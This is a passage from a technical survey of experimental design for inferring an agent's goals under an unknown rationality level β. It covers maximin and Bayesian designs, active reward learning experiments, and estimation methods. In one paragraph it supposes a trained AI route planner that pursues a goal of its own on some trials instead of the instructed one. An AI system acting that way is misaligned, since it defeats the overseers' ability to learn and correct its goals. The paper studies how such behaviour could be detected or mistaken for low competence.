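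|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume a slant of 2 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 78% | 0% |
| Maximise the average efficiency | 48.3% | 3.3% | 48.3% | 78% | 12% |
| Maximise the lowest raw discrepancy | 25% | 50% | 25% | 60% | 53% |
| Maximise the lowest efficiency | 31.25% | 37.5% | 31.25% | 68% | 64% |

The averaged design is a Bayesian T-optimal design. Dette and colleagues chose its prior so that every slant's efficiency counts equally. This design is barely better than the local one, because strongly slanted curves fill most of the range of slants and are easy to detect from the end doses, so missing the symmetric curves hardly lowers the average. When the slants extend beyond about 3.2 in each direction, the averaged design drops the middle dose and cannot detect a symmetric U. Averaging raw discrepancies with a uniform prior from −3 to 3 has the same result, because the strongly slanted curves also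 have the largest discrepancies.

Maximising the lowest raw discrepancy has the opposite problem. The discrepancy is always smallest at s = 0, so this method selects the best design for a symmetric U, whatever the stated range.

The standardised maximin design lowers average efficiency by ten points but guarantees at least 64% efficiency at every slant in the range. Widening the range barely lowers this minimum. Even if the slant can be any number, a design with 36% of the trials in the middle guarantees 63.9%. Dette and colleagues also prove that, for linear models in which the rival lacks p of the true model's terms, the lowest efficiency of the standardised maximin design is at least 1/p, which would be 50% here.

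Under certain regularity conditions, a maximin design is also the Bayesian design for some prior, a result Dette and colleagues take from earlier work. They show that in this example, for a symmetric prior, the Bayesian design puts a share (1 − E[s²])/2 of the trials in the middle, where E[s²] is the average squared slant, or none if that average exceeds 1. If the slant is equally likely to be −1/2 or 1/2, the average is 1/4 and the share is 37.5%, as in the maximin design. The maximin design's efficiency is lowest at those two slants, so an experimenter who prepares for the worst case in effect assumes the hardest parameter values in the stated range. Dette and colleagues recommend a prior when some values are more likely than others, and otherwise a maximin design or an uninformative prior.

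### Simulated tests

If a design scores higher on the criterion, a real test should detect the difference more often. Dette and colleagues checked this by simulating trials with 60 observations, a true slant of 1/2 and an F-test at the 5% level, with 250,000 runs. They compared two Bayesian designs against an even spread of six observations at each of ten doses. The design for slants between −1 and 1 used 18, 24 and 18 observations at the low, middle and high dose. The design for slants between −3 and 3 used 29, 2 and 29.

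Both Bayesian designs had more power than the even spread, and the one with the narrower prior had the most. The T-criterion predicts this order, with efficiencies at the true slant of about 64% for the narrower prior, 45% for the wider prior and 38% for the even spread. The even spread would need about 1.7 times as many observations to match the power of the narrower-prior design.

In a second simulation, the linear part of the curve stayed fixed while the quadratic part varied, so the slant often fell outside the ranges that the priors covered. The narrow-prior design still beat the even spread in every case, but the wide-prior design did so only when the quadratic coefficient was 0.3 or less. For larger coefficients, the curve is closer to a symmetric U, and two observations in the middle are too few to detect that shape.

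Dette and colleagues also replaced a tenth of the random errors with draws from a distribution that produces extreme outliers. All three designs lost power. When there was no dose effect, the F-test falsely detected one more often than its nominal rate with the even spread, and slightly less often than that rate with the Bayesian designs.

### A robust design for the original curves

To tell the Michaelis–Menten and EMAX curves apart, Dette and colleagues had to find the standardised maximin design numerically. They let the intercept range from −1.1 to −0.2 and k from 2 to 6, and again set m to 1. The resulting design puts 41.0% of the trials at dose 1, 20.5% at dose 1.36 and 38.5% at dose 2.

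When the intercept is −1, this design is far more efficient than the local design for −1/4. Calculating the criterion gives it an efficiency of about 64% for k from 2 to 6, while the local design mostly stays below 15%. An experimenter who knew that the intercept was −1 would put about half the trials at the middle dose and need roughly a third fewer in total. The guarantee covers only the stated range, which here includes both the wrong value, −1/4, and the true one, −1. An experimenter sure enough of −1/4 to leave −1 out of the range would have no guarantee at −1.

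Wiens studies a different kind of error, where the curves themselves are only approximately right. He compares a Michaelis–Menten curve with an exponential one, using 20 observations at concentrations between 0.1 and 5. If both curves are exactly right and their parameters are known, the best design takes all 20 observations at 0.3, where the curves differ most. If each curve may deviate slightly from its formula, the observations spread out to neighbouring concentrations and to the far end of the range. At the lowest noise level, the power of the more cautious of his two designs for this example falls from 73% to 54% against the least favourable deviations. Similarly, in choice data, people may not follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, and a prior on β does not account for that.

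### Computing the averaged designs

Bayesian T-optimal designs are hard to compute because the rival model needs a separate best fit for every parameter value in the prior. Dette, Melas and Guchenko (2018) explain in *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* that a prior with 100 points turns one comparison between two models into 100. In one of their examples, four curves could describe the response to a drug, which makes six pairs to compare. One curve has four uncertain parameters, each with three possible values, which gives 81 combinations. The three pairs that include this curve need 81 comparisons each and the other three need one each, for a total of 246.

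Atkinson and Fedorov's original algorithm adds one dose at a time, much like the one for the commuter's tests. It converges slowly and accumulates many doses that the final design doesn't need. The new algorithm, which first appeared in 2014, alternates between adding every dose at which the misfit has a local peak and finding the best shares for the current doses, discarding any dose whose share is practically zero. An improved method from 2013 had failed on the problem with 246 comparisons, but the new algorithm solved it in under 8 seconds on an ordinary computer. As the prior widened, the number of doses in the best design rose from four to six.

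This version assumes measurements with constant, normally distributed noise. Dette, Guchenko and Melas (2015), in *Efficient computation of Bayesian optimal discriminating designs*, extended it to the KL form of the criterion, although their examples use skewed continuous measurements, not choices. In a similar problem with 246 comparisons, the older one-dose-at-a-time method took about 28 minutes and the new one took 49 seconds. Under a different noise assumption, the older method failed and the new one took 33 seconds. In another example, a design for normal noise kept between 91% and 98% of the attainable efficiency under three skewed alternatives, so assuming the wrong kind of noise reduced efficiency far less than assuming the wrong intercept did in the EMAX example.

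### Recent work on unknown parameters

Local designs are still used despite faster algorithms. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) designs experiments around fixed "ground truth" parameter values, but calls this a key limitation and suggests a prior as the remedy. *Impact of the Error Structure on the Design and Analysis*, on enzyme reactions, turns to sequential designs, in which the experimenter re-estimates the parameters as data come in and uses the new estimates to choose the next trials. A local design may be good enough for estimating one known type of curve. *On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty* (Idais, 2026) investigates when such a design remains optimal under a prior.

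*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) treats worst-case design as a game against an opponent who decides how the data really arise. An unrestricted opponent can make the observations independent of whatever the experimenter wants to learn, so every design yields zero information. Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that ignores the reward has the same effect on goal inference. Abdulsamad and colleagues therefore limit how far the true process may depart from the experimenter's nominal model, measured by KL divergence. Under the worst departure within that limit, the experimenter should give each observation less weight in the analysis than Bayes' rule would. They treat the degree of caution, like the prior, as a modelling choice that the experimenter must make before seeing any data.

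A worst-case requirement can also apply to the experimenter's conclusions. *Resolution-Aware Experimental Design under Partial Identifiability* (Fotias, 2026) gives an example with four hypotheses, numbered 0 to 3, and a nuisance parameter that also takes the values 0 to 3. The observation is the remainder when the sum of the two numbers is divided by 4. An experimenter who knows the nuisance parameter can work out the right hypothesis from the observation, but without that knowledge every observation is compatible with all four hypotheses.

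Suppose the nuisance parameter is 0 nine times out of ten. The experiment then has a high expected information gain, and an analyst who takes the observation at face value is right 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases the analyst is wrong, and repeating the experiment under the same nuisance value would only strengthen the wrong conclusion. An analyst who assumed that β was 1 made the same kind of mistake about the careful commuter.

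Fotias lets the analyst report a set of hypotheses that remain possible, and prefers the experiment that makes this set smallest on average. The analyst must keep the risk of excluding the true hypothesis below a stated limit. That limit can apply on average over the nuisance parameter, at every value of it, or on average over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. The third option lies between the Bayesian and maximin approaches. In a simulated underground flow problem, protecting the worst cases led to a different choice of well test. In the difficult cases, the analysis then mostly left several hypotheses open instead of excluding the true one, as it had before.

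## Questions chosen with the wrong rationality level

In the dose trials, the analyst used assumed parameter values only to choose which doses to test, then fitted the curves to the data. In reward learning, an assumed β is usually used both to choose questions and to determine how much each answer counts for or against each candidate reward. Ghosal and colleagues separated these two uses in 2022, in what is still the clearest test of how a wrong β affects the choice of questions.

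### A robot with three kinds of question

In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, a robot tries to learn what a person wants on a 10-by-10 grid. Each tile has one of four colours, and a run ends in the bottom right corner. A reward function is a list of four numbers, one for each colour. The researchers treat this list as a vector of length 1, which fixes the scale of the reward, and spread 1,000 candidate rewards over the possible directions.

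The robot can ask three kinds of question. For a demonstration, it picks a starting tile and the person steers from there. For a comparison, it asks the person to compare two finished paths. For a stop signal, it shows the person a planned path and asks where to stop. The simulated person follows the Boltzmann rule in all three, but β may differ between them because steering can be harder than judging. The robot asks the question with the highest expected information gain about the reward, and it has to assume a β for each kind of question to compute this gain.

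The main measure of success is regret, the share of the attainable improvement over random behaviour that the robot misses by acting on the reward it inferred. A regret of 0 means the robot does as well as if it knew the true reward, and 1 means it does no better than acting randomly.

### Choosing the question and reading the answer

Ghosal and colleagues compared four versions of the robot. Each version chose its questions with either the correct β values or a single default value, and interpreted the answers with either the correct values or the default value. The result depended on the person's true β for each kind of question.

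| True β, demonstrations | True β, comparisons | True β, stop signals | Default β | Where the correct β mattered more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | Choosing the question |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 | Reading the answer |

In the first setting, the person steers almost at random but compares paths almost perfectly. A robot that takes this into account when choosing its questions asks for comparisons. If it then interprets the answers with the default β of 1, it only gives them less weight than it could. A robot that chooses its questions with the default β may ask for demonstrations, which contain almost no information here, and interpreting them with the correct β cannot add any.

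In the second setting, demonstrations are the most reliable kind of answer, and a robot that assumes a β of 10 for every kind mostly asks for them anyway. It asks good questions but treats the answers as far more reliable than they are. Ghosal and colleagues also tried a case in which the default β was too high for every kind of question and comparisons were the most reliable. In that case, β mattered both for choosing to ask for comparisons and for not overrating the answers.

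### Why overestimating β does more harm

With one kind of question at a time, a robot that assumed a default β of 1 did much worse than one with the correct β when the person was noisier than the default, but its regret was hardly higher when the person was more careful. Ghosal and colleagues explain the difference with three propositions.

One proposition concerns mistakes. Let β̂ be the rationality level the robot assumes, and suppose the person picks an option that is worse than the best one by g under the true reward. Under that reward, the robot's model gives the choice a probability of at most exp(−β̂g). For a mistake with g = 1, this limit is 37% at β̂ = 1 and about 1 in 22,000 at β̂ = 10. A robot that assumes β̂ = 10 can therefore nearly rule out the true reward after a single mistake. A second proposition is that the robot becomes more confident as β̂ rises, because its belief concentrates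 on fewer rewards.

The commuter's opposed test shows both effects. When the true β is 1, five choices favour the wrong goal 28% of the time. When this happens, an analyst who assumes β = 1 may put the odds for the wrong goal as low as 1.6 to 1, but one who assumes β = 10 puts them at 148 to 1 or higher.

The remaining proposition is meant to show that a low β̂ is safe, but it is not true in general. Under the proposition, if the person never makes a mistake, the true reward has the highest likelihood whatever β̂ the robot assumes. The proof shows that the true reward rates the chosen option at least as highly as every other option, but it does not compare the true reward with other rewards that favour the same option more strongly. For example, a commuter who wants to save money and never makes a mistake takes route A on every same-direction trial. At β̂ = 1, each of these choices has a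 probability of 73% under the money goal and 95% under the time goal, so the wrong goal has the higher likelihood. Scaling all reward vectors to the same length doesn't prevent this, because two vectors of equal length can still favour an option by different amounts. The proposition does hold in the opposed test, where the two goals favour different routes.

Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side when no good estimate of β is available. This is sensible for a robot that has to act on what it learns, because an error in the inferred reward adds no regret if it leaves the best behaviour unchanged. But when they measured the distance between the inferred reward and the true one, they found that underestimating β increased it. This is the error that matters to an experimenter who wants to know which goal an agent has. The analyst mistook the careful commuter for a hurried one by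 underestimating β, assuming 1 when it was 3.

### When a comparison is worth more than a demonstration

In the gridworlds, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons only for people with a high β, even though a demonstration lets the person pick from all possible paths and not just two. For noisy people comparisons were more informative, even when β was the same for both kinds of question.

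Most options reveal little about the agent's goal. Suppose two goals rate ten options. Two options are extreme, worth 1 unit under one goal and −1 under the other, and eight are mild, worth 0.2 under one and −0.2 under the other. Each goal favors half of each kind. If the goals start out equally likely, an agent with rationality β = 0.5 choosing freely picks an extreme option only 22% of the time, and its choice gives an average of 0.028 nats of information about its goal. Offering only the two extreme options raises this to 0.111 nats, about four times as much. At β = 5, the free choice gives 0.66 nats and the restricted one 0.69, because a more rational agent usually picks an extreme option anyway.

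With only two goals, then, the comparison never does worse than the demonstration. Demonstrations do better when there are many possible goals that depend on different things. Ghosal and colleagues analyse a small example in which a comparison can test only one concern at a time, so the experimenter has to guess which one matters to the person. A demonstration from a careful person reveals it at once. In this example, demonstrations become better than comparisons when β rises above about 1. A common approach in reward learning is to start with demonstrations and refine the result with comparisons, but these results don't support doing so when the person is noisy.

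### Calibration on a known reward

When Ghosal and colleagues calibrate β, their best estimate is the value at which a Boltzmann chooser would earn, on average, what the person earned. If an experimenter asks a commuter to save money, and on 73 of 100 trials the commuter takes the route that is £1 cheaper, the estimate is about 1. In their simulations, five answers on each of four known rewards gave an estimate of β with an average error of 0.05 to 0.06, and a robot using this estimate did about as well as one that knew the true value.

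The researchers also tested the method on seven people, aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by having the marker move six steps a second and keep sliding in its last direction unless the person pressed a key. For each reward, they estimated β from the data for the other four, then inferred the reward as if they did not know it.

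Using the estimated β values instead of a default of 1 improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was largest when the algorithm could select from both kinds of question (p = 0.0001). But the study had only seven participants, and its 35 trials are not independent because each person contributed five. The researchers also designed the interface to make the two kinds of question differ in difficulty, and a single default should do worst under that condition. The study shows that the effect can occur with real people but gives little information about its usual size.

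### Biases that a fitted β does not absorb

People also make systematic mistakes, so Ghosal and colleagues simulated several biases and fitted β as if the errors were random. Fitting β often helped. When the simulated person was both short-sighted and too attentive to the most intense moments, regret was 0.37 with the default β and 0.11 with the fitted β. A robot that knew the exact biases had a regret of 0.05, but the last two figures are hard to tell apart because the standard errors were about 0.1.

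Fitting β did not help with optimism, which was modelled as a belief that good outcomes are more likely than they are. The fitted β varied a lot from one reward to another, so a value fitted during calibration did not carry over to the reward the robot had to learn. When optimism or pessimism was extreme, no candidate reward fitted the person's behaviour well at any β.

Strong short-sightedness caused a different failure. When a simulated person valued a reward one step away at only a tenth of its worth, nearly all the candidate rewards fitted the behaviour about equally well, so the robot could not tell which was the true one. This happened even though the person behaved much like a Boltzmann chooser and the fitted β was stable across rewards. Besides checking for a good fit and a stable β, an experimenter therefore has to check that the rival goals fit worse.

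The guarantee that Skalse and Abate prove for a wrong β does not cover optimism, which amounts to a wrong transition function, or short-sightedness, which amounts to a wrong discount factor. In a companion analysis, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they find that even a very mild error in the assumed model of behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

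A better choice of question can sometimes avoid a bias that no value of β can account for. Ghosal and colleagues point out that a person's false beliefs about what actions lead to will distort a demonstration, because the person has to plan it, but not a comparison of two completed paths. An experimenter who suspects that the person is too optimistic about where actions lead can therefore ask for comparisons, even if the person steers well.

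### Why a trained system is harder to calibrate

Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that calibration assumes an experimenter can get a person to adopt a chosen reward. They cite a driving simulator in which this worked, and leave open whether it works in other settings. An experimenter cannot assume that a trained AI system will adopt a goal it is given, because whether it does is part of what the experimenter is trying to find out. Training the system on the calibration reward does not solve this problem, because training changes the system and may change its β.

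Suppose a route-planning system has a β of 3, and the experimenter instructs it to save money. It pursues that goal on 70% of trials. On the other 30% it pursues a goal of its own that favours the more expensive route just as strongly. With a fare difference worth 1 unit, it takes the cheaper route on 68% of trials, and the experimenter estimates β at 0.76, mistaking a difference in goal for a lack of competence. This low estimate can then lead the experimenter to misidentify the goal in a later same-direction test, where both goals favour route A. If the system is saving money in that test, it takes route A on 95% of trials. At β = 0.76 the money goal predicts 68% and the time goal 91%, so the experimenter concludes that the system wants to save time.

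The shared test from the commuter's example avoids part of this problem because it requires no instruction, but it still fails if the system has a third goal.

### Active inverse reinforcement learning with a known β

Much of the work on choosing questions still takes β as given. In active inverse reinforcement learning, a learner chooses the situations in which an expert demonstrates. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) choose each demonstration's starting position by its expected information gain and treat β as a setting of the algorithm. They tested the method on a 6 by 6 grid with unknown penalties for mud, water and lava, and on a 7 by 7 grid with a random reward on every tile. On both grids, it learned more about the reward than choosing at random or by the simpler rules they tried.

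Under one of these rules, from a 2023 paper by Kweon, Hwang and Park, the learner asks for a demonstration where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. The 6 by 6 grid contains a "jail" that the expert can never leave, where all actions have the same effect. A Boltzmann expert acts at random there whatever the rewards are, so the learner asked about the jail every time and learned nothing. Information gain avoids this problem by subtracting the unpredictability that would remain if the learner knew the reward. This subtraction is correct in the jail at any β, but elsewhere its size depends on β, so a learner with the wrong β can still choose a noisy situation over an informative one.

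The second paper, from August 2025, adds a guarantee. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that wants to imitate the expert's aims well enough that its expected loss stays below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. As long as no policy meets this standard, some situation exists in which one more observed action is expected to yield at least

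δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² / (4A²(A − 1)³S)

nats about the learner's possible mistakes. Here A is the number of actions, S is the number of states (for a grid, the number of tiles) and γ is the discount factor.

The bound relies on a state where the learner's favourite action may be the best one, or may be worse than another action by at least (1 − γ)ε. The expert takes the other action no more often than the favourite in the first case, and at least exp(β(1 − γ)ε) times as often in the second. Observing the expert therefore helps to tell the two cases apart, but it helps less as β falls, and the bound is zero at β = 0.

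When β(1 − γ)ε is small, the bound grows roughly with the square of β. The experiments used (1 − γ)ε = 0.01, so halving β from 4 to 2 cuts the guaranteed information to about a quarter and allows for about four times as many demonstrations. The bound is extremely loose, and Bajgar and colleagues don't claim that it is tight. For their 10 by 10 grid, with β = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, it allows for about 9 trillion demonstrations. A version of the method that gives more weight to states the learner is likely to visit met the same standard within 50 demonstrations. The theorem is useful mainly because it rules out getting stuck, as the older rule did in the jail.

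The experiments used 16 random instances each, with the rationality level β set to 4 on a 6 by 6 grid, 2 on an 8 by 8 grid and 4 on a 10 by 10 grid. On the smallest grid, the methods based on information gain learned the best behaviour within 10 demonstrations in every instance. On the 8 by 8 grid, an older method that asks about the situations with the highest risk of a large loss did about as well as those methods. On the 10 by 10 grid, Bajgar and colleagues found that learning the reward and learning to behave well call for different questions. A learner can choose between two actions once it knows which is better, but an experimenter who wants to know the goal may also need to know how much better it is.

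These results assume that β is known. If the expert's β is 2 and the learner assumes 4, the learner overstates the guaranteed information by a factor of about four and updates its beliefs too strongly, so the theorem no longer applies. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the approach to a lunar lander, simulated driving and two Atari games, again with β given. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the learner choose how the environment works, and reports that the learner then needs up to five times fewer demonstrations for an equally transferable reward.

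### Estimating β for each teacher or question

Researchers who train language models on human judgements face the same problem with many people at once, so the learner can choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) assumes that each person's rationality level, β, is known. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) adds a procedure for estimating β and weighs how informative a person's answers are against what they cost.

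A person may also be reliable on one topic and careless on another. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each person a separate β for each topic and choose the question and the person together to estimate the reward as precisely as possible. Their theory assumes the β values are known. In practice, they estimate them from earlier answers, so a poor estimate can affect both whom the learner asks and how it interprets the answer. According to the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), many methods still assume that a person's expertise is the same in every context.

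Other recent methods choose questions with an assumed β. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot sets a separate β for each feature of the reward before every question, based on what it expects the person to pay attention to. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), which learns which vibrations a user likes, takes account of the user's confidence, but this isn't available before the question is asked, so the method chooses each question with a fixed nominal noise level. This resembles the robot that chose questions with the default β and interpreted the responses with the correct one, which did badly when demonstrations were nearly random and comparisons nearly perfect. The harm is probably smaller for vibrations, because every question is a comparison and the system cannot pick the wrong kind of question.

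## Averaging over rationality and the weight of the prior

The robots in the gridworld experiments used one value of β for each kind of question, whether the default, a calibrated estimate or the true value. A Bayesian experimenter can instead put a prior density f(β) on β and average over it both when choosing tests and when interpreting the results. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) reviews the general method. Averaging removes the need to pick a nominal value, but in the commuter's same-direction test the choice of f can determine which goal the result favors.

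### Learning about the goal and learning about β

For each goal, the experimenter first averages the probability of an outcome y over β:

P(y | goal) = ∫ P(y | goal, β) f(β) dβ.

The information gain about the goal compares these averaged probabilities with P(y), the probability of the outcome when the goal is unknown too. With two equally likely goals it is

½ Σ P(y | goal) ln(P(y | goal) / P(y)), with the sum running over both goals and all outcomes.

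The joint gain about the goal and β uses P(y | goal, β) in place of P(y | goal) and averages the result over β. It equals the gain about the goal plus the gain the trial would give about β if the goal were known.

An exponential prior with mean 1, f(β) = exp(−β), puts 63% of its weight on values of β below 1 and 5% on values above 3. Under this prior, the first trial of each of the commuter's tests is worth the following amounts.

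| Test | Gain about the goal (nats) | Gain about the goal and β together (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Same-direction | 0.014 | 0.091 |
| Opposed | 0.026 | 0.048 |
| Shared | 0 | 0.053 |

An experimenter who maximised the joint gain would choose the same-direction test first, then the shared test, which cannot separate the goals by itself, and the opposed test last. One who maximised the gain about the goal alone would choose the opposed test first. That choice also depends on the prior over β. If the experimenter knew that β was 1, a same-direction trial would give 0.050 nats about the goal and an opposed trial 0.030.

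Feng and Marzouk (2019), in *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design*, give an even simpler example. An instrument measures a quantity of interest with strength d and a nuisance quantity with strength 1 − d, with equal noise in both readings. The information gain about both quantities together is largest at d = 1/2 (provided the noise variance is below 1/8), while the gain about the quantity of interest alone is largest at d = 1. Using d = 1/2 instead of d = 1 reduces the gain about the quantity of interest by up to 0.69 nats.

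Researchers who test human vision already use the narrower measure. They want to know a person's threshold, the weakest signal the person can reliably detect, and the slope of the response curve plays a role much like β. *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* describes psi-marginal, a procedure that averages over the slopes before computing how much uncertainty about the threshold the next trial is expected to leave.

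### What many trials add

The same-direction test yields 0.014 nats on its first trial, even though either goal can produce any choice rate above 50% with a suitable β. With the exponential prior, a commuter who wants to save money takes route A on 69.3% of first trials on average, and one who wants to save time takes it on 83.6%. The goal of saving time can also produce the lower rate, but only with values of β that the prior makes less likely, and all the evidence comes from this difference in plausibility.

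If each trial involved a new commuter with a new β drawn from the prior, and all the commuters wanted to save money, the evidence would grow by an average of 0.062 nats per trial and reach 5 nats after about 81 trials. With a single commuter, the evidence stops growing because all the trials share one β.

To see where it stops, write η for the log-odds of choosing A. Under goal 1, η equals β, so the prior density of η is f(η). Under goal 2, η equals 3β, so its density is f(η/3)/3. After many trials the experimenter knows η almost exactly, and the only remaining evidence is how plausible each goal made that value beforehand. The *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of all the data under goal 1 divided by their probability under goal 2, therefore tends to

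3f(η) / f(η/3).

For the exponential prior with mean 1, the odds in favour of saving money settle at 3 exp(−2η/3). This is about 1.5 at η = 1 and about 0.41 at η = 3, where the odds are about 2.5 to 1 for saving time. A careful money-saver with β = 3 produces η = 3, so the odds will favour the wrong goal however many further same-direction trials are run.

| Prior on β | Limiting odds if A is chosen 73.1% of the time (η = 1) | Limiting odds if A is chosen 95.3% of the time (η = 3) |
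|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1.5 to 1 for saving money | 2.5 to 1 for saving time |
| Exponential, mean 3 | 2.4 to 1 for saving money | 1.5 to 1 for saving money |
| Uniform from 0 to 10 | 3 to 1 for saving money | 3 to 1 for saving money |
| Log-uniform from 0.1 to 10 | Even | Even |

Raising the mean of the exponential prior from 1 to 3 changes which goal the test favors at η = 3. The uniform prior gives odds of 3 to 1 for saving money at any choice rate up to 99.995%, even though it looks neutral. This happens because goal 2 spreads the same probability over a range of log-odds three times as wide. A log-uniform prior, which gives equal weight to equal ratios of β, makes the two goals equally plausible except near the ends of its range. With limits of 0.1 and 10, the test provides no evidence for either goal at any choice rate between 57% and 99.995%.

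These verdicts are weak, but that is better than fixing β at 1, which gave odds of 160 to 1 for the wrong goal after 30 trials. If the exponential prior correctly describes the commuters the experimenter meets, and half of them have each goal, then 71% of those with η = 3 are trying to save time, as odds of 2.5 to 1 imply. The test is still poor. Even with unlimited same-direction trials and the correct prior, the expected information gain about the goal never exceeds 0.12 of the 0.69 nats needed, and an experimenter who always names the likelier goal is wrong about 31% of the time.

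### Adding opposed trials

A few opposed trials make the same-direction trials useful. Suppose that after a long run of same-direction trials, the odds for the careful commuter are 2.5 to 1 in favor of saving time. The experimenter now knows that β is close to 3 if the commuter is saving money and close to 1 if the commuter is saving time. On the opposed test, the first case predicts route A on 81.8% of trials and the second on 37.8%. Each opposed trial adds about 0.41 nats on average for the true goal, saving money, and about 15 of them bring the odds to 150 to 1 in its favor.

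This growth has no limit, because no positive β makes someone who wants to save time prefer the slower route. If the prior allowed negative values of β, the Bayes factor from opposed trials alone would approach a limit of f(β)/f(−β), which again depends only on the prior.

In a long experiment that includes opposed trials, the averaged likelihood under the wrong goal comes almost entirely from values of β near that goal's best fit. The log Bayes factor then grows at the per-trial rate given by the KL form of the T-criterion. If the true β is 1, this rate is 0.030 nats for opposed trials alone and 0.039 nats for the 85/15 mixture of opposed and same-direction trials. The prior still shifts the total, but the shift becomes negligible next to the evidence from the trials.

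Averaging over β for both goals therefore differs from using the Bayesian T-criterion, which averages only over the true model's β and refits the rival model at each value. The same-direction test scores zero on the T-criterion under every prior, because the rival can always fit the results perfectly. The test's information gain is positive because a result counts against goal 2 when goal 2 needs an improbable β to fit it. An experimenter who can run only a few trials and has good grounds for the prior can use that extra evidence. Without such grounds, the T-criterion is safer.

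### Whether both goals should share one prior

The calculations so far gave both goals the same prior on β, but the effect of that choice depends on the units of value. One unit was £1 for the money-saver and ten minutes for the time-saver. If the experimenter measured time in half-hours instead, route A would be better by 1 unit under either goal in the same-direction test. With the same exponential prior, both goals would then make identical predictions, and odds of 2.5 to 1 would become even, although nothing about the commuter had changed. To keep the original odds, the experimenter would have to give the time-saver's β an exponential prior with mean 3.

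Using a shared prior means assuming that £1 influences a money-saver's choices about as strongly as ten minutes influences a time-saver's. That may be true, but it is a claim about commuters that the choice of unit cannot establish. Ghosal and colleagues make a similar assumption when they use the same β for every candidate reward within each kind of question, which treats people who care about different things as choosing equally carefully.

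The log-uniform prior avoids the problem in the middle of its range, because changing the unit only shifts its limits. But it needs those limits. If it extended down to β = 0, nearly all its weight would fall on commuters who choose almost at random, and no finite set of choices could tell the goals apart.

Stating a separate prior for each goal in terms of log-odds is cleaner because log-odds have no arbitrary unit. The experimenter would ask how often people who want to save money take a route that is £1 cheaper and 30 minutes faster, and how often people who want to save time take it. The limiting Bayes factor is then the ratio of the two prior densities at the observed η, whatever units the rewards have.

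### Computing the averages

These calculations are easy in the commuter example. A trial has two outcomes, and n trials of one test have only n + 1 possible counts, so a computer can go through them all. Rainforth and colleagues recommend enumerating the outcomes whenever there are few of them. Enumeration becomes impossible when each outcome is a long path through a gridworld.

The usual alternative is nested Monte Carlo estimation. The computer draws a goal and a β from the prior and simulates an outcome. It then estimates the probability of that outcome under the drawn goal, averaged over fresh values of β, and the probability averaged over fresh values of both the goal and β. The log of the ratio of the first probability to the second, averaged over many simulated outcomes, estimates the gain. Bajgar and colleagues needed only the second average in their first paper on active inverse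 reinforcement learning, because a fixed β let them compute the probability of each demonstration under each reward directly. When β is unknown, the estimate requires the first average too.

Both averages contain random error, and taking logs turns that error into bias. Error in the probability under the drawn goal makes the estimated gain too low on average, and error in the overall probability makes it too high. Feng and Marzouk show that the net bias can therefore go either way, whereas without nuisance parameters the estimate is always too high on average. An experimenter who compares two tests with too few draws may choose the one with the more favourable bias. The method is also slow. According to Rainforth and colleagues, the mean squared error of basic nested estimates usually shrinks no faster than the amount of computation to the power −2/3, so ten times the precision takes about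 a thousand times the computation, compared with a hundred times for ordinary Monte Carlo.

Several methods reduce this computation. Feng and Marzouk reuse earlier model runs to concentrate the draws on parameter values that could have produced the simulated data. On their examples, this cut the mean squared error by several orders of magnitude for the same number of model runs. In *Small-noise approximation for Bayesian optimal experimental design with nuisance uncertainty* (2021), Bartuska, Espath and Tempone approximate the additional average over the nuisance parameters, and report that the total computation is comparable to that of a problem without them. Their *Laplace-based strategies for Bayesian optimal experimental design with nuisance uncertainty* (2023) uses Laplace approximations, which replace a probability distribution with a bell curve around its peak. This suits a well-measured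 physical constant better than β, because after many opposed trials the best β under the wrong goal is 0, at the edge of the permitted range, where a bell curve fits badly.

Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu (2026), in *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments*, train a neural network in advance to choose each next step from the results so far. Their training score includes the simulated truth among the alternatives in the overall average. This makes the score a lower bound on the information gain about the quantity of interest, so sampling error cannot inflate it on average. In one simulation, they want to learn how fast a patient absorbs a drug, and how fast the patient clears it is a nuisance parameter. After the same first dose for everyone, the network resumes dosing earlier in patients who clear the drug quickly, because the best experiment depends on the clearance rate.

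In a simulated bioreactor, Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu's adaptive method had about 30% less error than the best fixed schedule. In 10 of 5,000 runs, however, misleading early measurements led the network to stop feeding the reactor, and the estimates were poor. The researchers attribute these cases to insufficient training.

Adaptive experimenters who recalculate the expected gain before each trial must keep updating their beliefs about β, even though only the goal counts in the score. Rainforth and colleagues warn that they would otherwise ignore information they had already gathered. Choosing the best next trial can also be short-sighted. The shared test has an expected gain of zero as a first trial, but running it raises the expected gain of a following opposed trial from 0.026 to 0.028 nats, because the experimenter then knows more about how carefully the commuter chooses.

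### A prior from competence data

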